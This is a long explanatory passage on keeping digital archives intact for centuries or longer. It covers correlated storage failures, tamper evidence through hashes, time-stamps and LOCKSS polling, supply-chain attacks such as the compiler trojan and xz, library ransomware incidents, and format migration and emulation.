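Copies of a file can share a weakness even when they are stored in different countries. In a common-mode failure, one cause, such as a software bug, damages every copy. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose each of two copies has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is one in 10,000. If a tenth of each copy's losses come from events that destroy both, the chance rises to about one in 900.

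### What copies have in common

| What the copies share | How one event reaches all of them | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A fire or flood destroys the building, as a fire did to government files in South Korea in 2025 | Distant sites |
| Power | A surge or a long blackout hits every machine | Separate grids and generators |
| Hardware batch | A manufacturing defect makes drives fail at about the same age | Different makers and purchase dates |
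| Firmware, the software built into a drive | A bug stops every drive after the same number of hours | Different firmware and starting dates |
| Storage software | A faulty update deletes or overwrites data everywhere | Different programs, or an offline copy |
| Administrator | One mistaken command, or one stolen password, reaches every copy | No single person with access to all of them |
| Budget | The organisation stops paying for every site | Independent funders |
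| Legal jurisdiction | A court or government orders every copy deleted | Copies under other countries' laws |

Bad batches of hardware are a familiar problem. In *Correlated Failures* (2021), Rosenthal recalls that more than 1,100 Seagate drives at Backblaze once failed at 40 percent a year, and that Facebook had a similar experience, with a failure rate above 60 percent. Two copies on drives from such a batch are much less safe than one would expect from the average failure rate for all drives.

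One problem can also make another more likely. Rosenthal (2014) notes in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that operators make more mistakes under stress, such as during an attack, and that insider abuse makes an organisation more likely to run out of money. He calls these connections "a nightmare" to model.

### A tiny shared risk outweighs the rest

Finnveden's estimate of a 99.96 percent chance of keeping data for a billion years depends on five sites failing independently, each with a 0.001 chance of loss per day. If 1 percent of each site's losses came from events that strike all five sites at once, the chance of such an event would be 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per day, and the data would last only about 270 years on average.

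If f is the shared fraction and p is each site's daily chance of loss, the average wait for a shared loss is

1 / (f × p) days.

On average, the data lasts 1/f times as long as a site. The number of sites does not appear in this formula, so building more doesn't help. Faster repair doesn't help either, because a shared failure leaves no good copy to repair from. Even if each site lasted 20 years instead of Finnveden's 1,000 days, a shared fraction of 1 percent would limit the data to 2,000 years on average.

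The fractions below are illustrative, and the results include only shared losses.

| Share of losses that strike every site | Average time before a shared loss | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270 years | 2.6% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27,000 years | 96% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 million years | 99.96% | Practically zero |
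| 1 in a billion | 2.7 billion years | Over 99.999% | 69% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 trillion years | Over 99.999% | 99.96% |

To restore the original result, the shared fraction must be below about one in a trillion. Each site would lose its data about 365 million times in a billion years, and at least one other site would have to be unaffected each time.

If an institution's sites all run the same software, a bug could destroy every copy of its data without anyone intending it and without harming anything else in the world. The institution would have to count such bugs among the main threats to its data, although *AGI and Lock-in* describes global catastrophes and intelligent action as the only threats to widely scattered copies.

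### Bugs that reached more than one copy

In November 2019 HPE, a server maker, warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or three years, 270 days and eight hours. According to the bulletin in StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019), only new firmware could prevent the failure, and once a drive failed, nobody could recover it or its data. Because 32,768 is one more than the largest value a common type of 16-bit counter can hold, the firmware probably mishandled a counter that had reached its limit.

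HPE warned that drives put into service together would probably fail at nearly the same time. If two mirrored drives each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that the second fails within a day after the first is about one in 36,500. With this bug, two affected drives switched on together were almost certain to fail that close together. Starting the drives a month apart would have given the owner time to replace the first before the second failed.

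In February 2020, HPE learned of a second defect, which stopped drives after 40,000 hours, about four and a half years. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that both Dell and HPE had sold servers with the affected SanDisk drives, so a customer who bought from both companies for safety could still have stored every copy on drives with the same bug. Dell traced the bug to a check that compared a number with N − 1 instead of N.

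In July 2022 the main server of Hacker News, a popular discussion site, failed. Its operators switched to a fallback server, which also failed, and they had to restore the site from backups. Posts on Hacker News and elsewhere blamed the 40,000-hour bug, for which a fix had been available for two years. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Storage software can cause the same kind of loss even when no drives break. In February 2011, about 0.02 percent of Gmail users found their mail missing. Google kept copies in several data centres, but a bug in a storage software update deleted some of the mail from more than one of them. Google restored the messages from tapes, which it said it kept because they were offline and therefore protected from such bugs.

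### How often failures coincide in practice

The best-known measurements are in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010) by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, who studied a year of failures in dozens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. On average, a machine became unavailable about once every 4.3 months. They defined a burst as a series of failures that each began within two minutes of the next, and found that 37 percent of failures belonged to a burst of two or more machines, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance. Power cuts caused some bursts, and planned operating system upgrades were a major cause of correlated failures.

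They then modelled how long it would take for all copies of one piece of data to become unavailable at the same time. The results below compare the failures they observed with independent failures at the same overall rate. All the copies are in one cluster, typically in a single building.

| Redundancy | With the observed bursts | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 copies | 400 years | 1,400 years |
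| 3 copies | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years |
| 4 copies | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years |
| 5 copies | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years |
| Reed-Solomon code, any 8 of 12 blocks | 140,000 years | 49 trillion years |

Assuming independence exaggerates the result about threefold with two copies and by a factor of almost four million with five. Correlation also greatly reduced the value of fast repair. With a code that could rebuild data from any six of nine blocks, repairing 10 percent faster would have reduced unavailability by 19 percent if failures were independent. With the observed bursts of failures, even cutting repair time by 90 percent reduced it by only 6 percent.

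These are the times until one small piece of data becomes inaccessible, usually temporarily. A cluster holding millions of pieces would lose access to some of them far more often. *Tiered Replication* separates disk and other hardware failures, which can destroy data, from events such as software upgrades, which usually only make it unavailable for a while. Google's figures combine the two, so they are better evidence that correlation matters than of how often archives lose data.

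Drive failures are closer to permanent loss. *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2021) covers nearly a million solid-state drives at Alibaba, a Chinese internet company. About 19,000 failed in two years. Of these failures, 12.9 percent came within 30 minutes of another in the same machine, and 18.3 percent within 30 minutes of another in the same rack. With about five drives in each machine and an average failure rate of 1.16 percent a year, only about one failure in 200,000 would come that close to another in the same machine if failures were independent. The times come from a monitoring system, so some failures may have been further apart than recorded.

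Among machines with more than one drive, 88.6 percent used a single drive model, and failures were more likely to cluster where many drives were the same. *NVMe SSD Failures in the Field* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) later covered more than a million drives with a faster connection, also at Alibaba. Correlated failures were up to 14.7 times as common within a machine, and up to 1.8 times as common within a rack, as they were with the older type.

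None of these studies measures how often distant, separately managed archives fail together. Ford and colleagues assumed that data centres fail independently when they calculated that two copies in each of two centres would remain available for about 30 million years, nearly 80 times as long as four copies in one. According to a blog post about their study, also titled *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, historical failure data is of little use for predicting very rare events, which matter most for a long-lived archive.

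### Arranging copies to survive large failures

When many machines fail at once, the chance of losing a file depends on how the copies are arranged. Suppose a system stores many files, with three copies of each spread across nine machines. There are 84 possible sets of three machines. If the system picks a set at random for each file, it will eventually use all 84, and losing any three machines at once will then destroy at least one file. If it instead divides the machines into three fixed groups of three, only three of the 84 sets hold all the copies of any file, so the chance that three machines failing together will destroy a file falls to 3.6 percent.

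These fixed groups are called copysets. Asaf Cidon and colleagues at Stanford described the method in 2013 and calculated that it would reduce the chance of losing data in a power cut from 99.99 percent to 0.15 percent in a system of 5,000 machines. But each loss is larger, so the average amount lost stays the same. In the example with nine machines, each loss destroys a third of the files instead of about one in 84. Copysets would help protect an AI model whose weights fill thousands of blocks, because losing any one block could ruin it, but they wouldn't make a charter that fits in a single block any safer.

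Glacier, a storage system that Andreas Haeberlen, Alan Mislove and Peter Druschel presented in 2005, relies on massive redundancy. Its designers assumed that they couldn't predict which machines would fail together but could set an upper limit on how many would. In one configuration, Glacier turns each file into 48 fragments on different machines, any five of which can rebuild it. If 60 percent of the machines fail at once, the chance of losing a given file is about one in a million. With ten ordinary copies, which take slightly more space, the chance is about one in 165. But if 90 percent of the machines fail, Glacier's chance of losing the file rises to 47 percent, and if a bug erases every machine, the file is lost.

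### Offline copies and different systems

A bad update or a mistaken command cannot reach an offline copy, such as a tape on a shelf. Suppose the five sites lose everything to a software fault once in 270 years on average, and the custodian adds one tape with a mean life of 100 years. If the custodian checks the tape once a year and replaces it if it has failed, it will be unreadable about 0.5 percent of the time. If nothing destroys the tape and the online copies together, the average time before total loss rises to about 55,000 years. If nobody checks the tape, the average is only about 370 years.

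Checking a tape puts it at risk for a short time, because the custodian has to load it into a drive whose firmware or driver may be faulty. Using several tapes and checking them at different times reduces this risk. Installing software updates at one site at a time, with a long delay between sites, also gives the custodian a chance to notice a fault while good copies remain.

Using different software at different sites can, in theory, achieve more. Suppose three of the five sites run one program and two run another, and each program has a bug that wipes all the copies at its sites about once in 270 years. If the bugs are independent and the custodian restores a lost group of copies from the other group within a day, the average time before both groups are lost at once is about 14 million years. If 1 percent of the bugs affect both programs, that average falls to about 27,000 years.

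*Keeping Bits Safe* says that copies on different systems are much safer than copies on identical ones, but considerably more expensive to buy and run. Larger collections also have fewer affordable storage technologies to choose from. Different products can still fail in the same ways. Rosenthal cites a study that examined the full range of methods then used to spread data across an array of disks and found flaws in every one that could lose data.

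### Independent programmers make related mistakes

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the case for diverse software in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether radar readings justified launching an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time.

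But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different ones that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Using different versions still helped. The experiment's counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen versions would be wrong about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The experiment used student programs and one unusual task, so neither number applies directly to archives. But it shows that a custodian can't assume that two programs fail independently just because different people wrote them. Archives may also use the same file standards, textbooks and software libraries, which give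 different programs more ways to share a fault.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes majority voting as a safeguard for stored values. An institution could have many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately, then take a majority vote to remove random changes in their values. If all the systems came from one flawed model, the majority could share the flaw, and the vote would not correct it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that voting removes random drift, and they suggest testing and redesigning systems that behave badly in a systematic way.

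### Solar storms and other worldwide hazards

Some physical events could affect every site on Earth. The most often mentioned is a severe solar storm, in which the Sun throws out magnetised gas that disturbs Earth's magnetic field. The strongest on record struck in 1859. In a 2014 talk, Rosenthal described a more recent eruption that would have hit Earth if it had come nine days earlier, and cited an estimate that a comparable storm could cost up to $2.6 trillion worldwide.

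A severe geomagnetic storm would endanger power grids, because the changing magnetic field drives currents through long transmission lines and can damage transformers. It would not erase disks or tapes, since it changes the field at ground level by only a few millionths of a tesla, while reversing the magnetisation of a modern disk takes roughly half a tesla or more. During a long blackout, audits and repairs stop and unpowered flash memory slowly loses charge. Archives that could survive ten years of neglect should survive months without power, but people might be unable to read the data when they need it. Rosenthal points out that most of the information needed to recover from the storm exists only in digital form. A custodian could reduce this problem cheaply by keeping restart instructions on paper.

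Published estimates of the chance of a solar storm like the one in 1859 range from below 1 percent to about 12 percent per decade. At 1 percent per decade, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years is 63 percent. An archive meant to last for millennia must therefore be able to survive several.

Asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions are much rarer but could do more damage. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimated one in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently end civilisation this century. If such a disaster also destroyed every copy, and the risk never changed, the data would last a million years on average. To give the data a 99 percent chance of lasting a billion years, the institution would have to make the risk about 100,000 times smaller.

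Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a civilisation run by AI to be much harder to destroy than ours. It would not catch human diseases, and it could use nuclear power if dust blocked out the Sun for several years. They also expect that it could deflect asteroids and eventually spread to other planets. Copies on Mars would survive a disaster confined to Earth, but a faulty software update could reach them by radio in less than half an hour. Their custodians would still need to test each update before installing it.

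## Can an archive resist someone who wants to alter it?

Unlike random decay, an attacker can choose what to damage and when. Someone who can write to the archive can change a file and then replace its recorded checksum with a matching one, so every later audit passes. Even a cryptographic hash doesn't help if it is stored beside the file, because anyone who alters the file can compute the correct hash for the new version.

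Majority voting has the same weakness. Finnveden's daily vote among five copies corrects random errors, but someone with the passwords to three of the copies can change all three before the next vote, which will then overwrite the two good copies with the altered version.

Rosenthal (2014) says in *Talk at FAST BoF* that engineers can model random media failures with some realism, but not insider abuse or outside attack. Yet he reports that operators of large data stores told the LOCKSS team that such abuse and attacks were significant causes of loss. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that widely scattered copies would survive, but it excludes intelligent action from that claim.

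### Destroying, altering, forging and withholding

| Attack | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Erasing every copy of a charter | Copies that the attacker can't reach |
| Altering | Changing "two-thirds" to "half" in its voting rule | A hash that the attacker can't change |
| Forging | Adding an amendment with a false date | Signatures and time-stamps |
| Withholding | Encrypting the files and demanding money for the key | A readable copy in someone else's hands |

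Some defences create new risks. Encrypting an archive keeps thieves from reading it, but someone has to keep the key safe for as long as the data. Every extra copy of the key makes a leak more likely, but if the only copy is lost, no one can read the archive. The LOCKSS system uses no long-term secrets for this reason.

### Reducing an archive to one short number

If a custodian keeps a file's hash where an attacker can't change it, one surviving copy that matches the hash is enough, with no need for a vote among copies. A typical modern hash is 32 bytes, short enough to print in a book or carve into stone. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, extends this protection to any number of files.

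Suppose four files, A, B, C and D, have the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 71. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits.

- A and B: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which gives 51.
- C and D: 3 × 30 + 7 × 71 = 587, which gives 87.
- The two pairs: 3 × 51 + 7 × 87 = 762, which gives 62.

The custodian publishes the final number, 62, which is the root. Someone who later receives file C needs only two more numbers to check it: 71 (the hash of D) and 51 (the hash of A and B). They hash C, repeat the last two calculations and get 62. If an attacker had altered C so that its hash was 31, the result would be 83.

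An attacker could easily find other numbers that lead to 62 with this formula, but could not feasibly do the same with a real hash function. The proof also stays short as the archive grows. Checking one file among a million takes 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

### Proving when a document existed

A root shows that files have not changed since it was published, so the date of publication matters. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to date documents that would work even if the service issuing the dates were dishonest.

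In their main scheme, a client sends the service a document's hash. The service returns a signed certificate containing the hash, the time, a serial number and details of the previous certificate. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who made it. The service can't backdate a document, because the certificates that followed the false date have already gone out to other clients and contain no trace of the document. It can't postdate one either, because it would need details of requests that nobody has made yet. Anyone who doubts a certificate can check it against those of the clients who made the requests just before and after.

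A dishonest service could still invent a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious checker would follow. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service, in which the document's hash selects the members who must sign it as witnesses. If a tenth of all members were corrupt, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes to find one that selected 20 accomplices.

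In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested putting each day's hashes into a tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries worldwide keep newspapers, so a forger would have to alter every copy. Such notices soon appeared. A message quoted by May (1994) gives the page number for one in a newspaper's New York edition and describes plans to complete a new tree more than once a minute. Haber and Stornetta founded Surety to sell the service. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a weekly hash in *The New York Times* and says that customers can check their documents against it without the company's help.

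A time-stamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. It doesn't show who wrote the document or whether it is true, and someone could have altered it before the service received its hash.

Transparency logs, a newer version of the same idea, are public hash trees that the operator can only add to. Web browsers rely on them to expose false website certificates, such as those intruders issued in large numbers in 2011 after breaking into the Dutch company DigiNotar. Suppose an archive publishes one root for its first four files and another when it has eight. The new root combines the old one with the root of the four added files, so anyone who kept the old root can confirm with one extra hash that the first four files are unchanged. The operator could still show different logs to different people, who would find out only if they compared roots. Printing the root in a newspaper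 makes comparison unnecessary because everyone sees the same number.

Write-once media, such as recordable discs, make alteration physically difficult. But an intruder can burn a new disc and throw away the original, so the custodian still needs a hash kept elsewhere. The LOCKSS team decided against storing documents or hashes on recordable CDs because it considered such discs at least as unreliable as hard disks. The CDs that held the system's own software caused the vast majority of its errors.

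### Libraries that poll one another slowly

When LOCKSS began, journal publishers did not sign their articles, so libraries had no trusted hashes to check against. They compared copies with each other instead. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, designed a way to do this that an attacker could not quickly exploit. About every three months, each library's computer calls a poll on each item it holds, typically a year's issues of a journal:

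1. It invites 20 libraries, chosen at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with. At least ten must vote.
2. Each voter hashes its own copy together with random numbers created for that poll, so it can't reuse an old answer.
3. The caller makes the same calculations with its own copy and counts the matches.
4. If no more than three votes disagree, the caller keeps its copy. If no more than three agree, it fetches a replacement from a library that disagreed and counts again. Any other result raises an alarm, and librarians investigate.

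To replace a copy without raising an alarm, the attacker must therefore control almost every voter. If all 20 vote, at least 17 must be accomplices. Even if accomplices made up half of the caller's list, the chance of this would be only about one in 780. Each vote also requires a deliberately slow calculation, and because the library decides when to call a poll, even thousands of fast computers can't speed up the attack.

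Maniatis and colleagues tested the design by simulating 1,000 libraries. The attacker had unlimited computing power, knew all the system's settings and controlled some of the libraries from the start. These libraries behaved honestly for up to 20 years while recommending each other to the rest, then attacked for up to ten years. The researchers counted the damage as irrecoverable if more than half of all copies ended up bad.

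The outcome depended on how many trusted partners each library added back to its list after a poll. When these partners made up 10 percent of the list, no attack caused irrecoverable damage if the attacker controlled up to 34 percent of the libraries. At 34 percent, the attack raised a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by only 2.7 percentage points above what the initial takeover had already caused. When the attacker controlled 35 to 40 percent, at most 12 percent of the runs ended in irrecoverable damage. When trusted partners made up only 4 percent of the list, such damage became possible once the attacker controlled about 23 percent of the libraries.

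The researchers ran each combination of settings only 20 times, so they could have missed rare failures. They simulated only 30 years, which is a short time for an archive meant to last millennia, and the attacker took over libraries only once, at the start. The design relies on libraries running different versions of the software, because a flaw shared by all of them could let an attacker take over the whole network in a day.

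An attacker can also try to keep the libraries too busy to check their copies. In the simulations, about 60 computers could stop polls from finishing, although the libraries raised an alarm after nine months. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes a later remedy, in which each library considers poll invitations only about as often as it sends them.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

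Sometimes custodians have to agree on something that no hash can settle, such as whether to accept an amendment. Suppose archives A, B and C are deciding together, and one of them may be lying. A tells C "accept", but B tells C that A said "reject". C can't tell whether A gave two different answers or B is misreporting A's answer.

A fourth archive makes agreement possible. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f liars, so more than two-thirds must be honest. Four archives can tolerate one liar and seven can tolerate two, but Finnveden's five sites could tolerate only one. Computer scientists call this requirement the Byzantine bound, after a 1982 paper about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors.

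The bound applies when members can't prove who said what. If A signs its message, B can't misreport it. The honest members can then agree no matter how many others lie, as long as messages arrive on time, but the group depends on its signatures staying secure.

Rosenthal objects that systems built to this bound work perfectly up to the limit and then fail suddenly, with no way to recover. He compares them to a suspension bridge hung from solid rods. Engineers use stranded cables, although rods would be cheaper, because strands break one at a time and give warning. LOCKSS polls fail more gradually and raise alarms, but the simulations did not establish a number of liars below which safety is guaranteed.

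### Proof that goes out of date

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta cited the hash function MD4 as one that seemed reasonably secure. By 1996, the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin could produce two files with the same MD4 hash in seconds. Researchers produced such pairs for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017.

Such a pair of files is called a collision, and the attacker has to create both. A dishonest author could submit a harmless charter, keep a harmful one with the same hash and swap them years later. Matching the hash of a file that someone else wrote is much harder, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do it even for MD5. So an old hash of an honestly made file can remain good evidence long after someone finds the first collision.

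Signatures face a more serious threat. Common signature schemes depend on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a powerful quantum computer could solve quickly. Someone with such a computer could sign a new document in a dead official's name and backdate it. Hashes should be safer, because even a quantum computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a match for a good 256-bit hash by searching.

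In October 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published its final plan for replacing cryptographic methods that quantum computers could break, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030, when people may still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must have new signatures by 31 December 2031. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* notes that nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break the current methods. But earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years.

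Bayer and colleagues explain that an old signature can remain useful if the custodian time-stamps it together with the document, using a newer method, while the old method is still secure. Once anyone can forge the old signature, the new time-stamp will show that the original signature existed before forgery was possible. Time-stamps can be renewed in the same way. Haber and Stornetta had originally suggested renewing only the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this because, if the old hash has collisions, the same certificate can fit two different documents, and a new stamp on the certificate alone doesn't show which is genuine.

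RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes how to renew time-stamps. If only the signature on a time-stamp is ageing, the custodian puts a new time-stamp on the old one without reading the archive. If the hash function is ageing, the custodian has to read every file again and hash it with a new function. Rehashing the ten-petabyte national archive in the earlier example would take one machine about 116 days.

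If each method lasted 20 years, an archive would need 50 renewals in 1,000 years and 50,000 in a million. If each renewal had a 99.9 percent chance of being completed on time, the chain of proof would have a 95 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. Missing a renewal deadline doesn't damage any bits, but future readers may be unable to tell the original from a forgery unless they have other evidence, such as matching copies in many independent libraries.

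### A program that differs from its source code

People write programs as source code, which a compiler translates into instructions that a processor can run. Hashes can show that the source and compiled versions of safeguard code are unchanged, but not that the two match. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could hide a difference between them.

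An attacker can make a compiler recognise one particular program and secretly add a weakness whenever it translates that program. Someone reading the compiler's source code would see the trick. But most compilers are written in the language they translate, so people use the old compiler to build the new one. The attacker can therefore make the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both tricks to every new compiler it builds. The attacker then deletes the tricks from the source code, leaving it clean, but each compiler still passes them to the next.

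Reproducible builds are a partial defence. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date, so that different people who compile the same source get identical programs and can compare hashes. The comparison exposes tampering on one person's machine, but it can't expose a corrupted compiler that everyone uses, because they all get the same corrupted program.

Diverse double-compiling, a method developed by the computer scientist David Wheeler, can detect a corrupted compiler. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like an uncorrupted version of the suspect, although its bits will differ. The tester then uses the new compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and the build is reproducible, this second result will match the suspect bit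 for bit. The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be fully trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain the same corruption. An archive would have to preserve the unrelated compiler as well.

In 2024 an engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long found that someone had hidden a weakness in xz, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainers, and part of the attack was in the downloadable packages but not in the public source repository. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust.

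### Attacks on two large libraries

In October 2023 a criminal group called Rhysida broke into the British Library, copied about 600 gigabytes of files, and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. The Library refused to pay a ransom, and the group published stolen data, including personal information about staff and users. The attack mostly cut off readers' access to the collections without destroying them. The Library's own review, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), says it had secure copies of all its digital collections and their catalogue data, but lacked working systems to restore them on. A searchable version of the main catalogue returned in January 2024, but some other services stayed offline for more than a year.

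A year later, attackers stole about 31 million user records, including email addresses and scrambled passwords, from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages and other digital material. Attackers also defaced the Archive's website and knocked it offline by flooding it with traffic. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that the stored collections were safe. The Wayback Machine, which displays old web pages, returned within days but could not accept new pages from the public for several weeks. Any page that disappeared from the web in that time may be missing from the Archive, even though the attackers erased nothing.

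Outsiders can check part of Kahle's assurance. In 2017 a programmer, Peter Todd, combined the Internet Archive's hashes for about 750 million files into a hash tree and recorded its root hash in Bitcoin's public ledger. Anyone with one of those files and its proof can confirm that the file matches the 2017 version.

### Making corrections without letting attackers in

The designers of LOCKSS could assume that nobody ever needs to change a journal article quickly. People who maintain a charter or safeguard code will sometimes find mistakes in it, and a system that blocks every change would preserve those mistakes. Custodians can keep every old version and add corrections as new, dated versions. But they still need a rule for deciding which corrections count, and an attacker can exploit that rule.

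Suppose nine people each hold a signing key, and a correction needs a certain number of their signatures. Suppose also that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of obtaining each key and, separately, that each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when a correction is needed.

| Signatures required | Chance that the attacker can forge a correction | Chance that the holders can't approve a genuine one |
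|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 23% | 1 in 12 million |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in a billion | 61% |

These results assume the keys are independent. If all nine holders use the same signing device and it has a flaw, the attacker may get every key at once.

A waiting period gives honest custodians time to notice a forged correction and object. A charter amendment could wait a year with little harm. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the safeguard code, a year's delay would leave the code exposed, and an emergency procedure that skips the delay would give attackers another way in.

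## Will future machines be able to open the files and run the code?

Suppose an archive survives decay, disasters and attackers, and in the year 3000 an engineer recovers four bytes of a file intact: 99, 97, 110 and 33. Their meaning depends on the file's format, the set of rules for turning its bytes into information.

| Rule for reading the bytes | Result |
|---|---|
| One letter or punctuation mark per byte | can! |
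| One whole number, most significant byte first | 1,667,329,569 |
| One whole number, least significant byte first | 560,882,019 |
| Seconds since the start of 1970, most significant byte first | 1 November 2022, 19:06:09 |
| Red, green, blue and opacity of one dot in a picture | A faint greyish purple |

The four bytes don't show which rule is right. Many real files start with an identifying code (a PNG picture starts with eight fixed bytes that include the letters PNG), but the code only helps someone who already knows what it means.

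### How much explanation to store with a file

The OAIS standard requires an archive to keep "representation information" with its data, meaning whatever readers need to turn the bits into something they can understand. The third edition, from 2025, has too many changes from the 2012 edition to mark up, according to ISO's foreword.

The instructions for decoding a file must also remain readable. To decode a JPEG photograph, readers need the JPEG standard. If the archive stores that standard as a PDF, they also need the PDF standard, and if that is a PDF too, they can't open it without software that already reads PDFs. Printing both standards on paper solves this problem, but readers still have to understand technical English.

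An explanation of a file format may itself need explaining. The OAIS reference model lets an archive stop at what its "designated community", the people it has undertaken to serve, already knows. An archive that serves software engineers, for example, needn't explain what a byte is. But the community's knowledge changes, so the archive's staff have to notice what its readers are forgetting and explain it while someone still can. An archive left unattended for centuries would have no staff to do this, so its makers would have to explain far more at the start, preferably in text that people can read without a computer.

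### Converting files, and what gets lost

The most familiar way to keep files usable is to migrate them to a newer format while software can still open the old one. Some conversions lose nothing. For example, English text stored in ASCII, a code from the 1960s, is already valid in UTF-8, the usual code for text on the web, so none of its bytes need to change. A custodian can test other conversions by converting the file back and comparing it with the original.

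Often, though, the new format can't store everything the old one did. Converting a spreadsheet to PDF keeps the numbers but drops the formulas that produced them. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *The Bit List Report* describes STARDIVA, a video format that UN agencies used to record meetings with several soundtracks for simultaneous translation. Its maker no longer supports it, ordinary players can't show it correctly, and the tool the Coalition mentions can convert it only partially.

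Losses build up because each conversion starts from the output of the previous one. Suppose a file contains the number 3.46. One format stores a single decimal place, so the number becomes 3.5. The next stores only whole numbers, so it becomes 4. Both conversions rounded correctly, but converting the original directly to a whole number would have given 3.

The table below assumes that a file is converted once every 20 years and that each conversion loses a random 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the remaining features, such as formulas, footnotes and links.

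| Time | Conversions | Features left, losing 1% each time | Features left, losing 0.1% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 years | 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Real losses would probably slow down, since features that survive several conversions tend to be ones that most formats support. Errors from faulty processors would add to the losses.

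A custodian can avoid most of the losses from repeated conversion by keeping the original and converting a copy only when a reader asks for it. The LOCKSS team demonstrated this in 2005 by converting web pictures from GIF to PNG on request. The original and its checksum never change, and nobody spends money converting files that no one wants. The risk is that nobody notices that a converter is missing until it is too late to write one. If the only way to convert the old format to a current one is through several others, the losses build up again, but the original is still available if someone finds a better way.

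### Imitating the old computer

Emulation leaves the file and its software unchanged and replaces the old computer with a program that imitates it. This program, called an emulator, keeps a model of the old computer's memory, reads the old software one instruction at a time, and changes the model as the old processor would have changed the real memory. A 1985 word processor can then open a document from the same year with its formulas and footnotes in place.

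The emulator is itself a program, and the computer it runs on will become obsolete too. Custodians could run the old emulator inside a new one, but if each layer made the software ten times slower, five layers would make it 100,000 times slower. They could instead rewrite the emulator for each new machine, but that requires people who understand the old computer well. An emulator can also have small errors that appear only when running certain programs. And readers have to know how to use the old software.

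In about 2000, Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed a way around much of this. He suggested defining a very simple imaginary machine, the Universal Virtual Computer, that a future engineer could emulate by following a short written description. For each format, the archive would write a decoder, a program for this machine that turns files into plainly labelled data, such as the colour of every dot in a picture. A single emulator would then run every decoder in the archive. For old software, the archive would store an emulator of the original computer, also written to run on the virtual one. IBM and the National Library of the Netherlands tested the idea on image files.

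Such a machine can be very simple. With enough memory, a computer can carry out any calculation using a single instruction that subtracts one stored number from another and, if the result is zero or less, jumps to a given place in the program. To add 3 to 5, it subtracts 3 from a stored zero to get −3, then subtracts −3 from 5 to get 8. The machine's description fits in a paragraph, but everyday operations take many more steps than on a normal processor. Lorie's machine had a larger instruction set, which makes programs shorter but gives the future engineer more to build.

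The main weakness of Lorie's plan is that someone has to write each decoder now, for future users who can't report its mistakes. An archive could test part of the plan by giving the description to engineers who didn't help write it and checking whether their machines produce the right output.

### The BBC Domesday Project

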